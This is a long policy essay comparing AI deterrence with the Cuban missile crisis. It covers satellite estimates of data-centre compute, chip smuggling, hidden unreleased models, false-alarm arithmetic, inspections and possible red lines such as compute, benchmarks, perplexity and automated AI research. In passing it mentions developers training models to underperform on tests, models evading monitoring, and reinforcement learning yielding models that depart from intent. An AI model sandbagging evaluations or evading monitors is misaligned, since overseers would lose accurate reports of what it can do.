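A leader will feel that urgency only if somebody can tell that superintelligence is close. In 1962 Kennedy learned most of what he needed from one set of photographs, which showed what missiles the Soviets had brought to Cuba and roughly how far they could reach. Because such missiles have only one use, he could also tell what they were for. With AI, a government would have to learn each of these things separately. It can count a rival's data centres, electricity and chips fairly well, but it knows much less about what the rival's unreleased models can do. It may have no direct evidence of purpose, because the same machines can train a new model one month and run existing ones for customers the next.

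### Buildings, power and heat

Frontier AI data centres are at least as easy to photograph as the Cuban missile sites were, so the claim that AI progress is invisible applies at most to the software. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these data centres are too large and hot to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, provides good evidence for this, since its staff estimate the computing power of such sites from commercial satellite images.

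Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied the group's method to a campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof is a good guide to how much power the building can draw. Cottier and Bye used the type, size and number of the cooling units to calculate how much heat they could remove, and from this estimated the capacity of four buildings at 286 megawatts. They excluded some almost identical buildings to the north because these had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the company had available when each building opened. They estimated that the three buildings already running had about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, which analysts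 use as a common unit.

Analysts could tell that buildings were running because moving fans had left coloured ghosts in one satellite image and vapour hung over a cooling tower in another. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated log of the site, also cites parked cars as evidence that one building was running. It dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and shows the first building running by June 2025, so a government watching from orbit would have had about 20 months' notice. American sites are even easier to monitor because developers have to file permits with local authorities. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that combines these permits with satellite images and, sometimes, thermal images from drones.

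These estimates are rough. The 90 percent range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, almost a factor of four, partly because satellite images don't show the racks inside the buildings. Epoch AI has to assume that chips fill about 76 percent of the rack space, based on reports on the whole district. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differed much more, by a factor of 15. Its own count of more than 1,000 facilities came to over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States.

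Estimates of computing power based on cooling towers are good enough for some purposes. Horinger has about a fourteenth of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and no plausible mistake about cooling towers would close that gap. The estimates are much less useful to a leader who wants to know whether somebody inside one of the buildings is training a dangerous model.

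### Missing chips and smaller training runs

A count of chips at known sites misses any that have been smuggled elsewhere. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were reaching China this way. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia was still investigating one customer, the Singapore company Megaspeed, and had found no proof that it smuggled anything. If the manufacturer can't trace its own chips, a foreign analyst's count of a rival's stock will miss an unknown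 number of them.

Chinese developers can also use American chips without importing them. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that they do so remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote use of foreign computing at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million is about 12 times what Horinger has. Satellites can photograph the buildings in Malaysia, but according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the images may not show who owns a site's chips and who uses them.

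Outsiders have also been wrong about the training compute of leading models, the number of calculations used to train them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates for the company's Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic had made a similar correction in March 2025, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Sonnet 3.7 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, in a note that Willison (2025) reposted. Developers usually keep such figures from their competitors, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) points out, so mistakes like these can last a long time.

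Overestimating the computation needed to train a frontier model makes a rival look safer than it is. An analyst who thinks training takes 10²⁷ operations will dismiss sites that are big enough only for 10²⁶. By Epoch AI's figures, the chips at Horinger can perform at most 1.6 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. At 40 percent of that rate, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days, and the first building alone could do it in 11 weeks. Training at higher precision would take roughly twice as long. The fans on the roof would not reveal the training run, because they would turn as they do in any other month.

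According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need a great deal of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A country with very few chips would therefore find it hard to reach the frontier unnoticed, but one with many could hide a particular training run among its ordinary work.

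Developers can also spread a training run over several sites with fast connections between them, so that no single site has to look exceptional, though this slows the run somewhat. Even neighbouring buildings are hard to interpret. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, but notes that they may not be networked together.

### Models that nobody outside has used

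The best public evidence of a rival's abilities is the models it releases. Chinese companies increasingly publish their models' weights, so foreign testers can download and test the models themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a released model shows what its developer could do some time ago.

Anthropic has given an unusually clear measure of that delay. The charts Kaplan published on 4 December 2026 include three models the company had never released, dating from August, September and November. 机器之心 gives their scores on a scale that combines many tests. The best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. The September model scored 181.8 and the November model 186.3, which put the newest 6.9 points ahead of anything the public could use. By comparison, 4.7 points separated Fable 5, from June, and Fable 5.1, from August. Anthropic had had a stronger model since September, and outsiders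 learned of it in December because the company chose to tell them.

The hidden models are also the ones that matter most for an intelligence recursion, since a company can use a new model for its own research long before selling it. Publishing more figures would only partly help a rival see this progress. Kaplan warns that one standard measure, how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, misses everything the model gains from later reinforcement learning.

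Direct access to a laboratory doesn't settle how much AI is speeding up its research either. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had Anthropic's cooperation and a high level of access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research in October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain how to put it together. Even public models are getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A spy who copied every document in the building would be as uncertain as Anthropic's researchers, whereas Soviet engineers knew the range of their missiles.

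Espionage would still add a good deal to what a rival can see, though it would probably help China more than Western countries. In AI Frontiers, Arnold judges that China has the easier job because security at Western laboratories is "shockingly lax" and open societies put more limits on counterintelligence. Leading Chinese companies work closely with a state that can watch their employees. Leaks sometimes provide the same kind of information as spying. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a transcript in which DeepSeek's Liang talked in detail about the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's systems. Much of the analysis assesses whether technical claims are plausible, including another company's claim that it trained a very large model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

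Some of the information that reaches a foreign government will be deliberately false. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to spread disinformation that understates its progress. Companies looking for investors have an incentive to overstate theirs, so an analyst might have to adjust claims about the same project's abilities up or down depending on the document.

### The surprise over DeepSeek-R1

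In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less money and infrastructure than American developers were using at the frontier. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. According to a report that AI Frontiers quotes, senior officials who had served under Biden and under Trump said that R1 had surprised them, and it surprised many of the top American developers too.

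Arnold sees this as an example of the first of four problems with relying on observation, which is that chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress when a new algorithm can matter as much. The others are that AI may advance in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, that the work is spread across many laboratories and sites, and that spying on them can itself cause a crisis. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence will often also learn something about how to build it, and the rival may not care which the spy was after.

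Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, call DeepSeek's release a "strategic shock" because it overturned the assumption that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. They class it with the Soviet launch of Sputnik and the American estimate of 2002 that Iraq still had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. In each case analysts found the opposite of what they had expected, because a firm assumption had led Americans to underrate the Soviet Union and China and to overrate Iraq. Better cameras would not have corrected the assumption about China, since the important part of DeepSeek's work could not be photographed.

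R1 is only moderate evidence that a government would miss a decisive advance. The officials who said they were surprised may have ignored a warning, which Langan Riekhof and Lin list as one possible reason decision makers are caught out. The surprise was also brief, because DeepSeek published R1. A laboratory approaching a decisive strategic advantage would have strong reasons to keep its progress secret, and rivals might then not find out until it was too late to respond.

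### The same building with a different purpose

Even a government that knew a rival's chips and models well would have to guess what the rival was doing with them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives two hypothetical examples of how an AI company divides its computing power. In one, research on more capable models takes 66 percent. In the other, the company has agreed to slow down, and this research takes 20 percent while 51 percent goes to serving customers. The two companies' data centers could look identical from above.

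机器之心 reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Satellite images would be little help to Chinese officials who wanted to check this. The images could show that the machines were on, but Anthropic had never said it would turn them off.

A rival can also overestimate progress. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service, in effect an office software project. Officials in Washington then begin sabotaging it. Analysts would also have to work out whether such a project was civilian or military.

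### What a warning is worth

The risk of a false alarm depends heavily on how rare the real danger is. To use invented numbers, suppose that intelligence agencies watch 1,000 suspicious AI projects over the years and that 5 percent are decisive, meaning that they would give the rival a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose also that a warning sign, such as a laboratory suddenly stopping publication of its research, appears in 80 percent of the decisive projects and 10 percent of the others.

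| | Warning sign | No warning sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not decisive | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 projects that show the sign, only 40 are decisive, even though the sign is eight times as common in decisive projects as in others. If a rival attacked every project that showed it, about 70 percent of the attacks would be mistakes, and the rival would still miss the ten decisive projects that never show it.

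In the earlier model, an attack that averts 90 percent of the loss is worthwhile once the probability of a decisive advance is above 33 percent. If 5 percent of projects are decisive, a leader with one warning would narrowly hold back. At 6 percent, the same warning would raise the probability to 34 percent, and the leader would attack. No agency could tell whether the rate is 5 or 6 percent, because there has never been a decisive AI project.

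A second sign of the same quality would raise the probability from 30 to 77 percent, but only if it were independent of the first, and many signs would not be. A company about to launch a big product might stop publishing, buy more chips and tighten its security, all because of the launch. An analyst who treated these as three separate warnings would become far too confident. A rival can also hide the signs. If it did so for half of the 40 decisive projects that now give warning, the chance that a warning meant a real threat would fall to 17 percent, while the chance that a quiet project was decisive would rise from about 1 percent to 3.

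A photograph of a missile is much stronger evidence. Suppose that missiles in Cuba had been just as unlikely beforehand, at 5 percent, and that reconnaissance had an 80 percent chance of photographing them if they were there. If analysts mistook something else for a missile site only once in 1,000 cases, a positive identification would mean a 98 percent chance that the missiles were real. Reconnaissance in 1962 missed a good deal, but one clear set of photographs overturned September's official estimate. The difference comes almost entirely from the lower rate of false alarms. Kennedy could be nearly certain of a threat identified in the photographs even if reconnaissance missed as many real threats as the AI analysts do.

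### What inspections could add

An agreement to verify each other's AI work would help most by cutting false alarms, because honest developers could clear themselves. If inspections reduced the share of harmless projects that look suspicious from 10 percent to 2 percent, the chance that a warning reflected a real threat would rise from 30 percent to 68 percent. That would protect many innocent projects from attack. It would also bring the remaining warnings closer to the kind of trigger Kennedy had, which is presumably what supporters of MAIM want from verification.

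Dean and Larsen have worked out one way to do it. Each company would log the chip-hours, model and data used in every computing job, and auditors would check how much of the computing went to research on more capable AI. They say the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That would be impressive, but if the error is a share of all computing power, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could still have 60,000 unaccounted for. On the earlier assumptions, these would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days.

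Logs also cover only declared chips. Iran's undeclared nuclear work shows how much can happen outside an inspection system, and smuggled chips would not appear in anyone's records. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because small clusters that nobody monitors might soon be dangerous. A commenter pointed out in reply that the figures describe only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Whether small clusters become dangerous depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need, and that amount will probably fall as algorithms improve.

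People inside the laboratory could learn more than logs would show. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that the world "can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs". It proposes to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where the computing power goes. It also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. The first measure is directly relevant to detecting an intelligence recursion, and satellites could not provide it. But these arrangements are between American companies and evaluators they have agreed to admit. Chinese officials would have to trust those evaluators or send their own, and Arnold notes that the AI tools that might one day do this verification without human inspectors do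 not exist yet.

Secrecy would make it hard for a rival to send its own inspectors. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would hardly show a Chinese inspector material that a friendly evaluator cannot publish. The Soviets did not have this problem in November 1962, because an American sailor could photograph a missile on the deck of a freighter without learning how to build one. An inspection body might protect the secrets by reporting only its conclusions, as METR was free to do. But a leader deciding whether to risk a war would then have to trust those conclusions without seeing the evidence.

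## Whether gradual progress offers a line to enforce

If an inspector trusted by both governments could report everything a rival's laboratories were doing, a leader would know far more about the rival than Kennedy knew about Cuba. But the leader would still have to choose a point in the rival's gradual progress and decide that preventing the next advance was worth risking a war.

### What makes a line hold

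The American economist Thomas Schelling explained why some limits hold better than others. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station was a good choice mainly because each person could expect the other to think of it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he argued that enemies who can't negotiate freely tend to settle on limits that stand out in the same way, such as a river, a border or the difference between some and none. Poison gas in the Second World War was one of his examples. A rule of "no gas" avoided the questions that allowing some gas would have raised about how much, where and against whom.

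Schelling also described how a limit fails. A child told by his parents not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in. No single step seems worth a quarrel, so he stands up, then wades a little, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling called this salami tactics, the common name for taking what one wants in slices.

A line resists salami tactics if it stands out beforehand and even the smallest step across it is plainly a breach. Kennedy's warnings in September 1962 were vague, but "no missiles" met that test, since one missile able to reach Washington would have broken the rule as surely as 42. Netanyahu's line for Iran was set at a quantity of enriched uranium rather than at zero, but inspectors could weigh the stockpile to tell whether Iran had crossed it.

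For AI, people have suggested drawing the line at a certain amount of training computation, a certain test score, a certain accuracy in predicting text, or the point where AI takes over AI research.

### Training compute

A limit on training compute looks the most like a count of missiles, because developers can record the number of operations and a round figure such as 10²⁶ stands out as a threshold. But what a developer can achieve with that many operations keeps changing.

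If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, a model that took C₀ operations at the start takes

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. Let g be 3, an invented figure. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations when the governments agreed on the line would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later and 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four. The chips at Horinger, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days, could then reach the same ability in two days, and after four years in a few hours. A rival could stay under the limit the whole time and still build what the limit was meant to prevent.

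The governments could lower the number every year, but they would have to agree on g, which nobody measures precisely, and every cut would apply the limit to more ordinary research. A number that officials renegotiate annually also loses most of its value as a focal point, because the rival could reasonably ask why this year's figure was worth a war when last year's had been three times as high.

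A developer can also improve a model after the training run that the limit covers. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM* in April 2025, points out that later training and better software around a model can extend its abilities in ways its developers do not foresee. Delaney expects the United States to use salami tactics with hardware, slowly adding computing capacity and enlarging its training runs so that China never sees a clear break in the trend. Outsiders have already misjudged how much computation Anthropic's models took, as Kaplan's figures showed.

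### Test scores

A line based on what a model can do would avoid the problem of efficiency, because it would apply however the developer achieved that capability. But scores on any one test change quickly and depend on how the testers run it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. If a government had set its line at 80 percent that spring, Astra would have been below it on the standard setup and above it on the adapted one.

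Eight months is also a short time to negotiate anything. If the governments had started talks when the models scored 1 percent, they might have finished after the test could no longer distinguish strong models. Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes this pattern as typical of benchmarks. On MMLU, an older test, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Around 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can score only about 93 percent. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU results.

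An index that combines many tests lasts longer, but it shows how hard it is to say when somebody has crossed a line. Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5, in August 2025, to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. It did so in seven steps, the largest of them 3.2 points, and each score was uncertain by roughly that much. Suppose that a government had drawn its line at 160:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
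|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February | 156.2 | 153.7 | 159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March | 158.6 | 156.1 | 161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.7 | 159.0 | 164.9 |

The February model was probably below the line. The March model might have been above it, and the April model might still have been below. Fable 5, in June, had a lower estimate of 159.3, so even then a careful analyst could not have been sure that the line had been crossed. The government would have spent four months arguing about statistics, whereas Kennedy was shown photographs in a single morning.

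Progress isn't always this smooth. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a sudden improvement on its predecessors. On Anthropic's own index, it scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which amounts to about five months of extra progress at once. A jump like that would give a worried rival something definite to react to, but the rival would not have known what to forbid. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without much help from AI, and kept the details secret.

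Getting accurate test scores also requires the rival's cooperation. A developer that knew where the line was could decline to run the test or train its model to do badly on it.

### Perplexity

OpenAI has proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which is closer to the source of a model's abilities, and use it to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, made the case in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November and published OpenAI's own figures even though they would help its competitors.

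Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower figures mean better prediction. The model gives a probability to each possible next fragment of a passage. If p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, its loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures this on private code kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to resolve open problems in mathematics once it reached about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right fragment had risen from 37 to 47 percent.

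On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made perplexity part of a wider proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* set out their case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, but Altman and Brockman do not say where it should lie, who would check or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

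These gaps are forgivable in an opening offer to other companies, most of which have some interest in slowing down together. A government that wanted to enforce the limit against an unwilling rival would have to fill all of them. It would also have to enforce a limit that is meant to change over time. If an American company announced that its monitoring was now good enough and went past the first limit, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the company was developing AI responsibly or advancing in steps too small to provoke a response.

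Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, welcoming the idea of shared measures but listing three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The most important is that loss reflects only what a model learns in pretraining, when it learns from a mass of text, and not what it gains from reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models show how much this matters. The scores are from Anthropic's internal index of general ability.

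| Model | Loss after pretraining | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable by 12 points.

Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would respond to the limit. They could easily adjust their training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. Or they could comply and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous because it may be more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage of training, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed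 Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes Anthropic's warning that developers could use the time to find better ways to train. Kaplan's company has a commercial interest in how any limit works, but so does OpenAI, and the scores in the table are hard to dismiss.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that models with the same perplexity have improved about 52 percent as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If this held for the leading companies, a rival that obeyed a limit on perplexity for two years would still make about one year's worth of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if developers could improve their models only through the stages that the limit leaves free. They would then have a strong reason to work harder on those stages.

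The two companies' scores are not comparable either, since each measures loss on its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this does little harm at first, because perplexity is most useful for following one developer's models over time. That seems right, but it makes the measure better for tracking than for setting a red line that has to mean the same thing in two countries. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI could link mathematical discoveries to a loss of about 0.76 only after they had begun. Setting a line safely short of danger would require knowing in advance what appears at, say, 0.70.

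Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures together would show the danger more accurately than any one of them. But they would probably make a worse red line, because more measures would give conflicting results more often, and a rival accused of a breach could point to one that showed no breach.

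### AI research without people

Hendrycks and Khoja favour drawing the line at an intelligence recursion. They distinguish this from today's AI-assisted research, and think that a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation in a rival state would clearly warrant sabotage. This line has two advantages over the others. It is close to what governments would actually fear, and "no research without people" has the same form as "no gas".

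Abecassis objects that this line may come too late. Some people find it plausible that recursive self-improvement would go too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Even if it didn't, a rival that waited until a developer had set self-improving systems to work would be reacting about as late as it could. A permitted activity, such as writing software with little supervision, would then be only a short step from a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

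Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that this would give rivals plenty of time. But rivals can use only the time left after detection. If a recursion took six months and a rival discovered it after four, the rival would have two months to decide and act. In 1962 the Americans went 45 days without photographing western Cuba, and the crisis then lasted 13 days before Khrushchev gave way. A similar delay would fit within a recursion that lasted a year, but would use up all of one that lasted two months. The delay would also do more harm, because the state running the recursion would be advancing much faster.

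Hendrycks and Khoja's second answer is that inspections could support earlier lines if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence. Abecassis had already noticed that this is circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it may not know when to carry out the threat. It could threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI to get inspections, but Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would have reason to resist the blackmail.

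The growing automation of research blurs the line as well. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic some months later. Suppose that AI does a share f of the work in no time at all, and that people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

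1 / (1 − f)

A speed-up of 1.6 corresponds to a share of 37.5 percent. At 50 percent research would go twice as fast, at 90 percent ten times and at 99 percent 100 times. (Real research would gain less, because experiments take time on scarce chips whoever designs them.)

By this arithmetic, a developer could have AI do 90 percent of its research, leave the rest to people, and make a decade of progress in a year, and its research would still not be "without people". The step from 99 to 100 percent would be easy to notice, but most of the danger would have arrived before then. A company could also keep a few employees to approve whatever the AIs proposed. Whether those employees were doing research would be as hard to settle as what counts as an offensive weapon.

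Drawing the line earlier, at AI that could do AI research whether or not anyone uses it for that, is difficult for other reasons. Abecassis notes that AI abilities tend to advance together. A developer that improves a model's programming for its customers will probably also make it better at AI research, even unintentionally. Outsiders would find it hard to tell how much better it had become. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and only evidence from inside the companies can.

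One company has at least created a distinct event to watch. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. A treaty could in principle refer to the first such use, but this event would recur with every new model, and the 14-day wait is about as long as the Cuban crisis.

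Abecassis concludes that the line should move much further back, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A rival can count these physical things, and sabotage is more likely to stop them. But such a line would prevent advanced AI altogether, along with its benefits. It also could not be set at the conspicuous point of no data centres, because China alone already has more than 1,000, so a government would have to specify how many more are too many.

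### The gap between rivals

All four candidates limit how advanced a rival's AI may become. Delaney argues that the gap between American and Chinese AI matters instead. If the United States reached superintelligence a week before China, it would not automatically become supreme. China would be unlikely to lose its power if its AI always remained nearly as good as American AI.

A fixed limit could therefore fail in two ways. The United States might cross it without endangering China, because China's own models were a few weeks behind. Or the United States might stay below it while China fell so far back that the American lead became decisive anyway.

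A limit on the size of the gap would be a strange red line. If Washington declared that it would not tolerate a Chinese lead of six months, China could cross the line without doing anything new, because American companies had a bad year. Washington could not tell China where the line was without revealing how good unreleased American models were. How large a gap is dangerous would also depend on the pace of research, since a lead that matters little now could amount to years of progress once recursive self-improvement had begun.

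Khrushchev could meet Kennedy's demand on his own, whatever the Americans did with their missiles, but a state that has to keep its lead small can comply only by watching its rival and slowing down whenever the rival does. Two governments might agree to do this, but they would have to cooperate continuously, and neither could enforce the agreement with a single threat.

Remler (2026), in the CNAS report *Red Lines*, takes the opposite view, that Washington should judge Chinese AI by what it can do and "not how far behind" it is. A Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens Americans even if an American system is better. Remler and Delaney are both right, because they are worried about different things. A cyberattack does damage once the attacker is skilled enough, whoever else has that skill, whereas domination requires that the other side be unable to respond.

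Despite its title, Remler's report does not give the United States a line to enforce. Its clearest thresholds are three rough levels of hacking skill: basic exploitation, multi-step attacks, and complex operations that a system carries out alone. Remler uses them to assess Chinese models, and his six recommendations are for testing, security alerts, reports on the Chinese industry and talks with allies. He also complains that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months after the models were released. A government that takes this long to assess a model anyone can download would struggle to act in time even if recursion were fairly slow.

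These levels would also make awkward red lines because American models reached them first. Remler wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, could already complete tasks suited to a mid-level human hacker, and expected Chinese systems to reach that level sometime in 2026. Washington would struggle to persuade anyone that an ability American companies had been selling for a year was intolerable in Chinese hands. Kennedy faced a milder version of this problem over the American missiles in Turkey, and resolved it by agreeing to remove them.

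### The defence of vague lines

Perhaps a red line for AI doesn't have to be clear. Besides giving the example of the American power grid, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that laws often rely on deliberately loose words such as "reasonable", and people obey them. They consider tax law, which tries to do without such words, unusually fragile. But they agree that a threat to respond to something as empty as "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations. Delaney adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has specified exactly what a jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever shoot one down.

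Vagueness does help against salami tactics, in which a rival advances in small steps. If the rival knows that the line is at the twentieth step, it can safely take 19. A vague line makes every step risky, because any of them might bring a response.

Each step that draws no response makes the next one seem less risky to the rival. To use invented numbers, suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the threat is a bluff, and that if the threat is real, each step has a 10 percent chance of setting it off. The risk of the first step is then 5 percent. After ten steps with no response, the rival should put the chance of a bluff at 74 percent, and the risk of the next step falls to 2.6 percent. After 20 such steps, it is about 1 percent. If the threat is real, the rival therefore grows bolder as its steps presumably become more dangerous to the other side.

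The examples of successful vagueness also differ from AI in what they leave uncertain. Everyone could recognise a Russian jet entering Estonian airspace or the lights going out in an American city, so the uncertainty is mostly about how the other side would respond. The same is true of American policy on Taiwan, which Abecassis uses to illustrate deterrence. The response is deliberately ambiguous, but the implicit line is a large-scale attack, which nobody could mistake. With AI, the event itself is also unclear. People can live with the word "reasonable" in law because a court will eventually tell them what it meant. There is no such court between states, and Fearon's theory of war begins from that fact.

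Hendrycks and Khoja, as well as Delaney, answer that a state can show where its line is by enforcing it gently. It would start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, and the rival would learn from them what had gone too far. This is the best argument for doing without a precise line, since it gives the two sides a way to create a focal point where none exists. But it works only if the rival understands the message. If a training run fails, the developer might blame its own engineers. If it finds evidence of sabotage, it still has to work out who was responsible and which of its many recent advances provoked them. Anonymous sabotage might still deter AI development in general, but it is hard to see how a rival could learn from it which kinds of development to avoid.

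Mild sabotage might also become routine. Abecassis has seen this in tabletop exercises about superintelligence, in which the players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. The result was fairly stable. Both sides kept advancing, somewhat more slowly, and Abecassis had yet to encounter a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. The sample is small, as Abecassis admits, but players who tolerated sabotage as routine had not learned where the other side's line was. The saboteurs were also using salami tactics, since each attack was only one more small step.

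## Demands about civilian technology on a rival's own soil

Even if both governments understood a red line on AI, one of them would have to enforce it inside the borders of another nuclear power. Kennedy never had to do this, because the missiles were in Cuba, an island close to Florida and thousands of miles from the Soviet Union. Their location gave him several advantages that a leader would lack against a rival's AI.

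### What the location gave Kennedy

Soviet missiles had to reach Cuba by sea, so the American navy could block their route. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Rx Naval Quarantine*, Kennedy ordered the navy to stop any ship carrying offensive weapons to the island, whatever its nationality, and the operation had most of the features of a classic blockade. Ships with other cargoes could continue. The quarantine could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but it put pressure on Khrushchev without killing anyone.

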